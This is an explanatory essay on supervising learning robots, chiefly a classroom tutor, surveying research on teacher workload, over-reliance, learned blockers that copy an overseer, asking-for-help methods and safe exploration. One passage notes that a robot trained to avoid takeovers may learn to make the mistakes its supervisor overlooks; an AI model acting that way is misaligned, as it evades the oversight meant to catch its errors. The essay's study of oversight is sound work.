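A supervised robot saves a teacher's time only if she has less to do as it learns. This did not happen with the food-web tutor, although the teacher felt that her work was getting easier. Senft and colleagues had predicted that she would accept more of the robot's proposals, reject fewer and start fewer actions herself, but all three numbers stayed roughly constant over the 25 children.

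### Why the teacher's work didn't shrink

Senft and colleagues fitted a straight line to each count. Session order explained 2% of the variation in accepted proposals, 9% in rejected proposals and 0.1% in the teacher's own actions. None of these trends was statistically significant. With one teacher and 25 sessions, the study could have missed a modest trend, but the robot clearly did not take over most of the work.

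The teacher's diary describes three rough phases. In the first three sessions she concentrated on making the robot behave well and paid little attention to its proposals. At one point she cancelled all of them "in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". From about the fourth session to the eleventh she looked at the proposals but gave them little credit, and she rejected many to slow the game. From the twelfth session on she let the robot carry out many of its proposals, but she never trusted it completely. Late in the study she found the robot really easy to control, yet she still tended to stop even valid proposals.

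The diary doesn't contradict the counts, because the teacher's work could get easier even if she had no less of it to do. She had learned to use the tablet, and by then she could monitor the start of a session while typing notes on a laptop. This is a benefit, but it comes from the teacher's practice rather than the robot's learning.

Senft and colleagues' main explanation is that the robot proposed actions too often, which overloaded the teacher and sometimes left her too little time to judge a proposal properly. In the minute of tutoring they published, the robot proposed an action every 7.5 seconds on average, and a proposal was waiting for her answer about a quarter of the time. They suggest giving teachers more control over the learning program's settings, which could include how readily it proposes actions.

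Hurried cancellations may also have spoiled the robot's training data. When the teacher cancelled a good proposal to get it off the screen, the program stored a score of −1 for a correct action. It would then have been less likely to propose that action when it was needed, giving her another reason to distrust it.

Another reason a robot of this kind talks too much is that it stays silent only if every action it has learned scores below the threshold, and each cancellation lowers the score of just one action. Suppose it has learned five actions, and each scores below the threshold in half of all situations, independently of the others. All five score below it in only (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, of situations, so the robot would propose something in the remaining 97%. The exercise coach had the same fault, and Winkle and colleagues found that its adjustable threshold made no difference to how often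 it made suggestions.

In an earlier experiment, the supervisors' work did shrink. Senft and colleagues asked ten members of a robotics research group to supervise a robot while a second robot, playing the child, sorted pictures into happy and sad. Each person spent ten minutes each with a robot that learned from them and one that made random proposals. People who started with the learning robot overrode 31% of its actions, and then 68% of the random robot's. Those who started with the random robot overrode 50% of its actions, and then 46% of the learning robot's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The "child" did about equally well with both robots.

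Random proposals are easy to improve on, and a simulated child is much simpler than a real one. But this robot also had only four options, and one was to wait, so supervisors could teach it to wait by example, like any other action. It made a proposal only after the "child" had moved or had done nothing for five seconds. The wait option and this timing rule would be easy to add to the food-web tutor, and they might reduce the teacher's work more than a better learning algorithm would.

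Fewer taps would still not free the teacher to do something else. Senft and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that their method reduces how often a supervisor has to act, but not how much attention she has to pay. This is a serious limitation in a school, because robot tutors are proposed partly to make up for a shortage of adults for one-to-one teaching, and a robot that needs an adult to watch each session doesn't relieve that shortage. Watching can even become harder if the robot adapts in the wrong way. *Control Without Control* (2026), a study of assistive robots that adjust to their users without explicit commands, reports that people generally found the robots less work, but monitored one of the two more closely when its behaviour didn't match their expectations.

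### When approving becomes a habit

The food-web teacher trusted the robot too little. As a robot improves, its teacher becomes more likely to trust it too much. Researchers call this over-reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when one shouldn't. Because this definition is about behavior, a teacher who says she distrusts the robot still over-relies on it if she lets its bad proposals through.

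People who supervise reliable machines tend to stop checking them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software written and tested by generative models, cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which even experts lost their vigilance because the automation was consistently right, and regained it when the automation's reliability varied. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar pattern among experienced software developers, who take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says.

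Other duties make this worse. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a system that handles more security alerts automatically when the human operator is overloaded. It warns that this can train the operator to approve things without thinking, and that complacency grows when people do several tasks at once, as a schoolteacher running a class would. None of this research involved a robot tutor, so it shows that the risk is real but not how large it would be in a classroom.

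Even attentive supervisors make poor corrections. In the *Q-OIL* (2026) experiments, eight people experienced in operating robots remotely watched simulated robots learn three tasks and took over when they thought it necessary. The researchers used a fully trained policy to estimate whether the person's action was better than the robot's. By that estimate, it was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the case. Steering an arm by hand is harder than choosing a remark from a list, so a teacher choosing remarks may do better. But a program that stores every correction with full weight, as the food-web tutor did, will store the mistaken ones that way too.

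*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that people form their own judgement before they see the machine's answer, and cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced over-reliance. With SPARC, however, a teacher who first had to choose an action herself would save no effort. The paper also recommends planting occasional errors to keep reviewers alert. A robot tutor could occasionally show the teacher a deliberately bad proposal to see whether she cancels it. The designer would have to ensure that the robot never carried out such a proposal, even if she stayed silent.

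### A program that copies the overseer

If a person can't watch indefinitely, perhaps a program can learn to do it instead. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Trial without Error*, using reinforcement learning in three Atari games. They wanted the learning program to avoid every catastrophic action, even at the start of training. A catastrophic action is one that the overseer would not accept even once. For a car learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, but driving slowly is tolerable.

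At first, a person watches every step. When the program is about to take a catastrophic action, she blocks it, a safe action replaces it, and the program receives a penalty. The computer records each situation, the proposed action, and whether she blocked it. Engineers then train a neural network, the blocker, to predict her decisions. Once the blocker does well on examples it hasn't seen, it takes over from her permanently. Unlike a shield built from a written rule, it needs only her decisions. The researchers preferred false alarms to missed catastrophes, so they set its threshold to stop some harmless actions too.

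Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching each game in slow motion for about four and a half hours. In Pong, the forbidden action was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. Neither game had any catastrophes, compared with more than ten thousand in each without oversight, and the programs still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the blocker cut the rate from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. It sometimes misclassified situations unlike those in its training data.

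Even when the remaining rate is low, the number of catastrophic actions depends on how many decisions a robot makes. If a blocker for the food-web tutor let a catastrophic action through once in 10,000 decisions, and the tutor made 120 decisions per session, one would get through about every 83 sessions. A school that ran four sessions a day would see one roughly once a month.

The quality of the overseer's labels also mattered. An earlier blocker for Road Runner had allowed 0.002 deaths per frame. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training examples, and the retrained blocker allowed a twentieth as many deaths. These overseers had designed the experiment and knew what to look for. A blocker trained on the food-web teacher's cancellations would copy her habit of cancelling good proposals. It would probably be safe, but the robot might say so little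 that it helped children no more than the passive robot did.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties alone, so the program lost many points for a catastrophe but nothing blocked the action. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised program but never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while it trains on other things. A program that had mastered the game sometimes gave the forbidden action a probability of one in a billion and at other times 30%. A supervisor who leaves because the robot has stopped making a mistake may therefore leave too early, unless the robot also stops learning.

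### What it costs to train a blocker

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the time a person has to spend:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time she needs for each observation, and N is the number of catastrophic actions the blocker has to see before it is reliable. The ratio ρ (rho) is the total number of observations divided by the number of catastrophic ones. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

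C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The ratio was this low only because an untrained program keeps attempting the forbidden action. After the program had learned not to move the paddle to the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with the trained program, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 working days of eight hours each.

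The formula implies that anything that makes a robot safer around people at the start, such as a cautious policy or a short list of actions, also makes its serious mistakes rarer and the blocker slower to train.

The food-web tutor made a proposal about every 7.5 seconds, and a teacher can't speed this up by reacting faster, because the child sets the pace. If half of the proposals are badly timed, she would see 120 examples of bad timing in 7.5 × 2 × 120 = 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. If one proposal in a thousand would seriously upset a child, collecting 120 of those would take 250 hours, about 80 times as long as all the teaching in the school study. A blocker could therefore learn fairly quickly to stop the tutor from interrupting, but it would be much harder for it to learn to recognise the rare remarks that would seriously upset a child, which the teacher is mainly there to prevent.

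Newer networks that already recognise scenes and process speech would probably need fewer than 120 examples of a simple mistake, but serious social mistakes are more varied than the one in Pong. One blocker can serve many robots, so the teacher's time spent training it is spread across all of them. The Pong blocker stopped every catastrophe by several other learning programs, including one trained to seek the forbidden zone. Engineers could also lower ρ by making a program attempt bad actions, as Saunders and colleagues suggest. With children, these attempts would have to happen in simulation or only on the teacher's screen.

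The method also works only for catastrophes that someone can prevent at the last moment. The researchers chose such cases because no overseer can save a point in Pong if the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. A teacher can stop a tactless remark just before the robot makes it, but if a child slowly loses interest after forty acceptable remarks, there is no single remark for the teacher or the blocker to stop.

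### Asking less often

Another way to save the teacher's time is to have the robot call her only when it needs help. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present SPARQ, a method that treats a person's attention as limited. The robot asks for the right action when its performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. After each question, it must wait before asking again.

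Muraleedharan and Anamika J H tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube. Without help, the arm succeeded 61% of the time. With SPARQ it succeeded every time and used 13.2% of its budget of questions, compared with 26.6% for an arm that always asked. But an arm that asked at random also succeeded every time and used slightly less, 12.6%. They explain that the task was so simple that help was about equally useful at any moment. The experiment is good evidence that constant help can be wasteful, but it doesn't show that SPARQ picks better moments to ask than random selection does.

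The simulation did not include a user, and the rule would not protect one. The rule depends on the robot's learning progress, so a robot tutor that was improving steadily would make a hurtful remark without asking first. If the tutor had just asked about something else, the rule would prevent it from asking about the remark.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a test in which human operators supervised a robot while they sorted objects into categories. A program trained in simulation decided when to alert them, based on how well the robot was coping and how much a person's help was likely to achieve. It sent fewer alerts than a rule with a fixed threshold, and the operators reported less work and got better results, but they still found it hard to divide their attention. When they checked the robot themselves, they looked for whether it had stopped, slowed down or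 gone back to places it had already explored. These signs are useful when the worst outcome is a delay, but they wouldn't help a supervisor catch a robot tutor about to say the wrong thing, because it wouldn't slow down first.

### Letting a program step in

The newest methods automate much of the operator's work. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that learn tasks such as plugging in a USB connector or hanging up a spoon. In an earlier method, HIL-SERL, a person watches the arm as it learns and takes control when it gets stuck or moves somewhere unsafe. Their own method, AutoSERL, does both with rules based on a single recorded movement.

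If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the recorded path, the program guides it back, unless that would take it back to a part it has already passed. If the arm gets stuck near its target, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the recording. In the main experiments, the program stopped helping once the arm had completed the task with fewer than ten interventions.

The trained arm succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts on each of the six tasks, after 8 to 45 minutes of training per task. AutoSERL trained faster than HIL-SERL on three tasks, tied on two, and was two minutes slower at inserting the USB connector. It learned to hang the spoon in 35 minutes, for example, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL. AutoSERL didn't need an operator to correct the arm, but a person still had to mark which attempts had succeeded. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one recording doesn't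 contain enough information for tasks that can go wrong in many different ways.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, address this limitation with a program that learns when to help and how. It chooses between letting the arm act alone, steering it toward a successful recording, and running a set of pre-programmed movements suited to the task. Each use of help costs points, so the program has a reason to stop helping as the arm improves. It also makes the arm work unaided from time to time to see how well it can cope. Lin and colleagues compared four methods on five tasks, including folding a towel and wiping a whiteboard:

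| Method | Who or what usually steps in | Success after training | Training steps under a person's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | A person | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | Rules based on one recording | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | A recovery program trained beforehand | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | A program that keeps learning when to help | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL did less well here than in its developers' own tests. In one attempt, the gripper closed without catching a ring. AutoSERL guided the arm back to the recorded path, and the arm carried on without the ring. UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again.

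The saving in hands-on control is large, since 0.77% of a 100-minute training run is about 46 seconds. That figure doesn't include time spent watching, and an operator still had to be ready to stop the arm if it did something unsafe, mostly early in training. People or programs helped the arm during 56% of the training steps, about the same share that a person controlled with HIL-SERL, so the total amount of help didn't fall. The figure also doesn't include the work of preparing the pre-programmed movements. The researchers tried leaving these movements out on two tasks, and the arm never succeeded on either.

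Both experiments took place on tabletops with no user present. This matters because AutoSERL steps in only after the arm has strayed or got stuck, which would be too late to stop a tutor's bad remark. UniIntervene++ can step in before anything goes wrong, but it learns when help is worthwhile from the results of earlier attempts, including failures. If a tutor learned this way, children would experience those failures. A conversation also has no recorded safe path to return to, because the next child will give different answers.

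A teacher could still borrow the idea of testing the robot unaided, without letting it act unsupervised. She would operate the robot herself for a few minutes while the program recorded, without showing her, what it would have proposed and when it would have proposed nothing. Comparing that record with her own actions would show which kinds of action she could safely stop checking. She also would not have to review proposals during the test, and they would not influence her choices.

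## Can a taught robot improve on its teacher without experimenting on people?

A robot that only copies its teacher will copy her mistakes too. If she always praises children a little late, so will the robot. If she never lets a stuck child struggle for a minute, the robot has no example of this and won't try it. García and Fernández object that when a robot learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, their quality heavily limits how well it can perform.

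Copying can remove some mistakes. Suppose a teacher gives the best hint 80% of the time. A program that always picks her most frequent choice would give the best hint every time. But if she gives the wrong hint 80% of the time, the program will give the wrong hint every time. To correct a habit like that, the robot needs to know what its actions achieve, which is hard to learn without trying them on someone.

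### Learning how the world responds

Demonstrations can supply some of this knowledge, as Abbeel and Ng (2005) showed in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*. They worked on autonomous helicopters, where exploration can be disastrous. Their first crash happened when a human pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges to explore the helicopter's limits, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

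Their method uses a pilot's demonstrations to build a model of how the helicopter responds to the controls. The program calculates the best policy for that model and tries it on the real helicopter. If the policy does about as well as the pilot, the program stops. Otherwise, it adds the record of the failed attempt to its data, rebuilds the model and calculates a new policy. It never takes an action just to find out what will happen.

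Abbeel and Ng proved that this process very probably ends after a limited number of attempts. With enough demonstrations, the model accurately predicts how well the pilot's policy would do. The calculated policy does at least as well in the model, so if it does much worse in reality, it must have reached states where the model was wrong. Each failed attempt supplies data for correcting the model in those states, until there are no more errors to correct.

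The pilot doesn't have to fly well, because the proof requires only that the model is accurate for at least one good policy. Even bad demonstrations can be enough if they pass through the right states. This answers part of the objection, because a program that has learned how the world responds can calculate a better policy than the one it observed. However, the theorem guarantees only that the program will roughly match the teacher.

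The theorem assumes that the designer knows the reward in advance, that the states either form a finite list or change according to a linear equation, and that the robot can make repeated attempts from similar starting points. A classroom meets few of these conditions, and the failed attempts would be tutoring sessions with real children. Although every action would be the program's best guess, a guess based on a poor model can still upset someone.

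The proof also asks for an enormous number of demonstrations. Apart from a logarithmic factor that makes it larger still, the number that guarantees success with a finite list of states is

4096 × S³ × A × H⁵ × R³ / α³

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of decisions per session, and R the largest reward per decision. α is the largest shortfall from the teacher's total reward that the designer will accept. For a toy tutor with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 decisions per session, and R and α both equal to 1, the formula gives 1.6 trillion sessions. This figure is for the worst case, so a real program might need far fewer, but the proof doesn't establish how many.

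*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) notes that halving the acceptable error requires about 8 times as many demonstrations and about 32 times as many interactions with the environment. It argues that exploration is still crucial for good performance during learning, since it takes abundant demonstrations to reduce the need for exploration.

### Can a robot explore until it finds the best policy?

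Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that letting a robot explore for as long as it needs to surpass its teacher can be fatal. They considered a learner that is certain to eventually act as well as possible from wherever it is, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such a learner can never rule out that an action that has failed a hundred times will bring the highest reward forever on the next attempt, so it has to keep trying every course of action in every situation that keeps recurring.

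If one of those courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the learner each time, the learner's chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. In the long run, the learner either destroys itself or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The proof covers any event the learner could cause, so under the same assumptions it would apply to a tutor upsetting a child so badly that the child never comes back.

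One of the theorem's assumptions is that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever, which is surely true of a classroom. But a robot tutor doesn't need to be optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. An engineer can turn exploration off after a month and accept that the robot may have missed a better policy. So the theorem doesn't imply that a tutor that explores for a while will do serious harm. It does mean that a designer can't promise both that the robot will eventually find the best policy wherever it is used and that it will avoid every disaster it could cause.

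Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action it currently estimates will earn the most reward. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and almost never hands over control.

Mentee was tested on a simulated grid where some squares dispensed rewards and others were traps that penalized the agent forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and collected more reward than she did. It also outperformed three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. This shows that an agent can surpass a safe but aimless mentor by learning which of the places she visits are worth returning to,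 though a good schoolteacher would be harder to surpass.

Mentee's exploration is safe if its mentor is safe, but Mentee can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own beliefs. The proof assumes that the possibilities Mentee considers from the start include the mentor's policy and the true environment.

Cohen and colleagues prefer to have a person veto dangerous actions if she can recognise them. They warn that she may avoid a complicated dangerous sequence only because it would never occur to her, and then fail to see the danger when the learner proposes it. SPARC's food-web tutor proposes only actions its teacher has already used, so she has some experience of each one. If a robot invented its own actions to surpass her, she would have to judge actions she had never seen it take.

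### Asking a mentor less and less often

A learner that asks for help also has to need less help over time without becoming dangerous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied when this is possible. They use "catastrophe" to mean any harm that nobody can repair.

They first show that, in the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor about an ever smaller share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. This happens when there are so many unrelated kinds of situation that the learner has to guess in most of them.

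They then proved that a learner can do nearly as well as its mentor under stricter assumptions. The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. Her advice must also carry over between similar situations. If x is the current situation and x′ is one the learner has asked about, then

difference in safety ≤ L × distance between x and x′

The left side compares the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe in x when it takes the mentor's action for x with its chance when it takes her action for x′. The learner doesn't need to know the constant L. It predicts what the mentor would do, and asks her when she has never chosen that action in a similar enough situation. As the planned number of decisions grows, both the total extra risk and the share of decisions on which the learner asks fall toward zero.

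The share can fall very slowly. For T decisions and a state with n features, the proof gives an upper limit of roughly T to the power −1/(4n + 2). Halving this limit takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many decisions with one feature and about 262,000 times as many with four. With the food-web tutor's 210 features, the multiplier has 254 digits. The learner may do better than the limit, but the proof gives a school no reason to expect that the teacher could soon stop answering questions.

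A real teacher probably doesn't follow a fixed policy either. At one point the food-web teacher cancelled every proposal, and later she let many through. The assumption about similar situations may be easier to defend in a clinic. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. It is much less clear how to measure the difference between a child who is concentrating and one who is close to tears.

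Their 2025 paper extends the guarantee to a learner that must also earn rewards and can never start over. This is closer to tutoring, where nobody can reset the child. But the guarantee is still relative to the mentor's performance, so the learner could meet it just by doing as well as she does.

An earlier result by Kosoy (2019), which both research groups describe, goes further. The learner takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one, the learner's results approach the best possible. Kosoy's result assumes a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the environment, and a classroom doesn't meet that assumption.

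The idea is still useful for a robot tutor. Suppose a teacher sometimes gives a stuck child a hint and sometimes waits. If waiting works better, the robot could learn to wait more often than the teacher does, without doing anything she wouldn't do. But if she never waits, the robot can't find out that waiting works.

### Combining demonstrations, takeovers and rewards

Engineers often start with demonstrations and then let the robot improve through reinforcement learning. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) did this in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* for tasks such as stacking blocks with a simulated robot arm. A program rewarded only for finishing a task almost never gets a reward by moving at random. With a small set of demonstrations, the program learned about ten times faster than with reinforcement learning alone, and it often became better than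 the demonstrator.

This is direct evidence that a taught robot can surpass its teacher. However, the arm improved by trying its own movements in a simulator, where a fallen block does no harm. It still needed those experiments, although the demonstrations made them more productive.

A person can take control of a real arm when an experiment goes wrong. In HIL-SERL, the program stores demonstrations in one memory and what the arm does during training in another. It stores the person's takeovers in both and learns from a mixture of the two. Because it also receives a reward for success, it can learn to use its own movements if they work better than the person's.

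Lin and colleagues found that HIL-SERL's success rate after training ranged from 75% for folding a towel to 90% for inserting a USB connector. People controlled the arm for 77% of the training steps for the towel and 52% for the connector. Their own automated method, with training budgets matched to HIL-SERL's, needed 29 to 131 minutes per task. The experiment compared training methods, so it doesn't show whether the arm became better than the people who taught it.

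RLIF requires less skill from the teacher. The program treats the moment a person takes over as a negative reward and learns to avoid the behaviour that led to it, so it doesn't have to assume that the person's correction was nearly perfect. This is a sensible response to the evidence from *Q-OIL* that experienced operators' corrections were often no better than the robot's own actions, because someone who steers a robot badly may still know when it is about to hit a wall.

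RLIF still depends on the teacher noticing mistakes. A robot that learns to avoid takeovers may learn to make the kinds of mistake she overlooks. If she often interrupts good actions, as the food-web teacher did, the robot will learn to avoid those too.

### Training with people in the way

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained mobile robots near people, whereas robot arms usually learn with objects. In one task, a wheeled delivery robot had to drive down a 2.5-metre-wide corridor without hitting obstacles or pedestrians. Some people walked across its path during training.

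The robot chose a speed and turning rate five times a second while a supervisor held a joystick, ready to take over. It received no reward for completing the task. When the supervisor took over, the program moved its value estimate for her action toward +1 and its estimate for the action she had interrupted toward −1. It then passed these values back to earlier states using a version of the Q-learning update without the reward. The robot could therefore learn to avoid the situations that led to a takeover, as well as the action that triggered it. The program also penalized departures from the supervisor's actions.

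Training took less than 15 minutes, including about 7 minutes of supervised driving. Peng and colleagues compared the result with a robot that copied a similar amount of human driving:

| Corridor test | Success with copying | Success with takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping when someone suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

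In a second task, a four-legged robot had to follow a person across an empty car park. It succeeded in every test, including 20 sharp turns of a kind nobody had shown it in training. The copying robot lost the person on every sharp turn.

These results show that takeovers can be much more useful than the same amount of recorded driving, but there were too few trials to show that the robot can be trusted among strangers. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the robot failed twice with a walking person, by either colliding or getting stuck. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

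The study also doesn't show that the robot surpassed its supervisor. The method assumes her actions are the best ones and trains the robot to reproduce what she wants. The trained robot did better than a copy of her recorded driving, but nobody compared it with her own driving.

### What can a robot learn from recorded sessions?

A robot can try to improve by learning from records of old sessions instead of running new ones, a method called offline reinforcement learning. The records have to include both the action the teacher chose and what happened after it.

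Suppose the records contain 1,000 moments when a child was stuck. The teacher gave a hint in 100 of them, and the child fed an animal soon afterwards in 70. She encouraged the child in the other 900, and the child fed an animal in 540. The teacher's mixture of responses worked 61% of the time. To estimate how well a different policy would have worked, a program can weight each result:

estimated success = average of [ result × new probability of the action / old probability of the action ]

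The result is 1 if the child fed an animal and 0 otherwise. For a policy of always giving a hint, each hint has a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10 and each encouragement has a weight of 0. The estimate is 70 × 10 / 1,000 = 70%. If the comparison is fair, the robot could therefore improve on the teacher's 61% without any new experiments.

If the teacher gave hints mainly to children who were already close to the answer, hints would look more effective than they are. The program can correct for this only if the state includes whatever she noticed about each child. The CK-12 website avoided the problem by assigning its hints at random, but this meant experimenting on students first.

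If the teacher never took an action, its old probability is 0 and the formula would divide by zero. The food-web teacher never had the robot move an animal all the way to its food, so her sessions contain no evidence of how children would have reacted. A program can guess from similar actions, such as moving the animal closer, but it can't check the guess against the records.

Ordinary Q-learning makes this worse, because its update uses the highest estimate among all the available actions. Suppose five untried actions are each really worth 0.5, and the program estimates them at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The update will use 0.9. A robot that was still learning with children would try that action, get a lower reward than estimated and lower the estimate. A program that learns only from records can't make that correction, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier actions.

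Abbeel and Ng use a formula that shows how far a model built from limited data can be wrong about a new policy:

error in predicted total reward ≤ H²εR + ηHR

H and R are again the number of decisions and the largest reward per decision. ε is the largest error in the model's probabilities for familiar combinations of state and action, and η is the chance that a session includes an unfamiliar combination. With 120 decisions, R = 1, ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, the prediction is within about 2.6 points of the truth. If the new policy reached an unfamiliar combination in half of all sessions, the limit on the error would rise to about 61 points, roughly half of the largest possible total.

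Engineers therefore often keep the new policy close to the recorded actions. This makes the policy's results easier to predict but limits how far it can improve on the teacher. A teacher could make the records more informative by letting the program choose at random whenever she considers two actions equally suitable. This would still be an experiment on children, but only with actions she was already willing to use.

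### Loosening the supervision

Winkle and colleagues propose that the teacher should decide when a robot is ready to work alone, because she has seen how its proposals changed as she taught it. She can start supervising again later if the robot needs more teaching or will work with more vulnerable people.

The amount of supervision can also depend on the job. Senft and colleagues intended from the start for the food-web tutor to work alone, but Winkle and colleagues never planned to remove the fitness instructor from the gym completely.

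Letting a professional make this decision is sensible, but her confidence is a weak measure of the robot's competence. The teacher in the food-web study never fully trusted the robot, although it did as well without her on every measure the researchers compared. Another teacher might trust a robot too soon. A teacher could also count the robot's serious mistakes. If she sees none in n independent proposals, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, she would have to watch 3,000 proposals without a serious mistake, which would take about 6 hours of tutoring at the food-web robot's pace.

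Even a rate of one in a thousand would mean a serious mistake about every 12 sessions. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, she would need more than 60 hours without a serious mistake. The calculation also assumes that she notices every serious mistake, that later children resemble the ones she watched, and that the robot's policy doesn't change.

Lin and colleagues gradually reduced the supervision of their robot arm. After the arm had passed several unaided tests in a row, the program let it work for longer periods without help. The program shortened those periods if the arm strayed too far or a safety stop interrupted it. As the arm's success rate at moving a ring rose from 0 to 88%, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%. A teacher could similarly let a robot tutor act without approval for one minute, then two, while she watched, but she would have to judge for herself whether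 each minute had gone well.

If the robot starts exploring to surpass its teacher after she leaves, nobody is there to correct it or stop a bad action. It would be safer to let the robot compare actions she accepts while she is still watching, and to stop updating its policy before she leaves.
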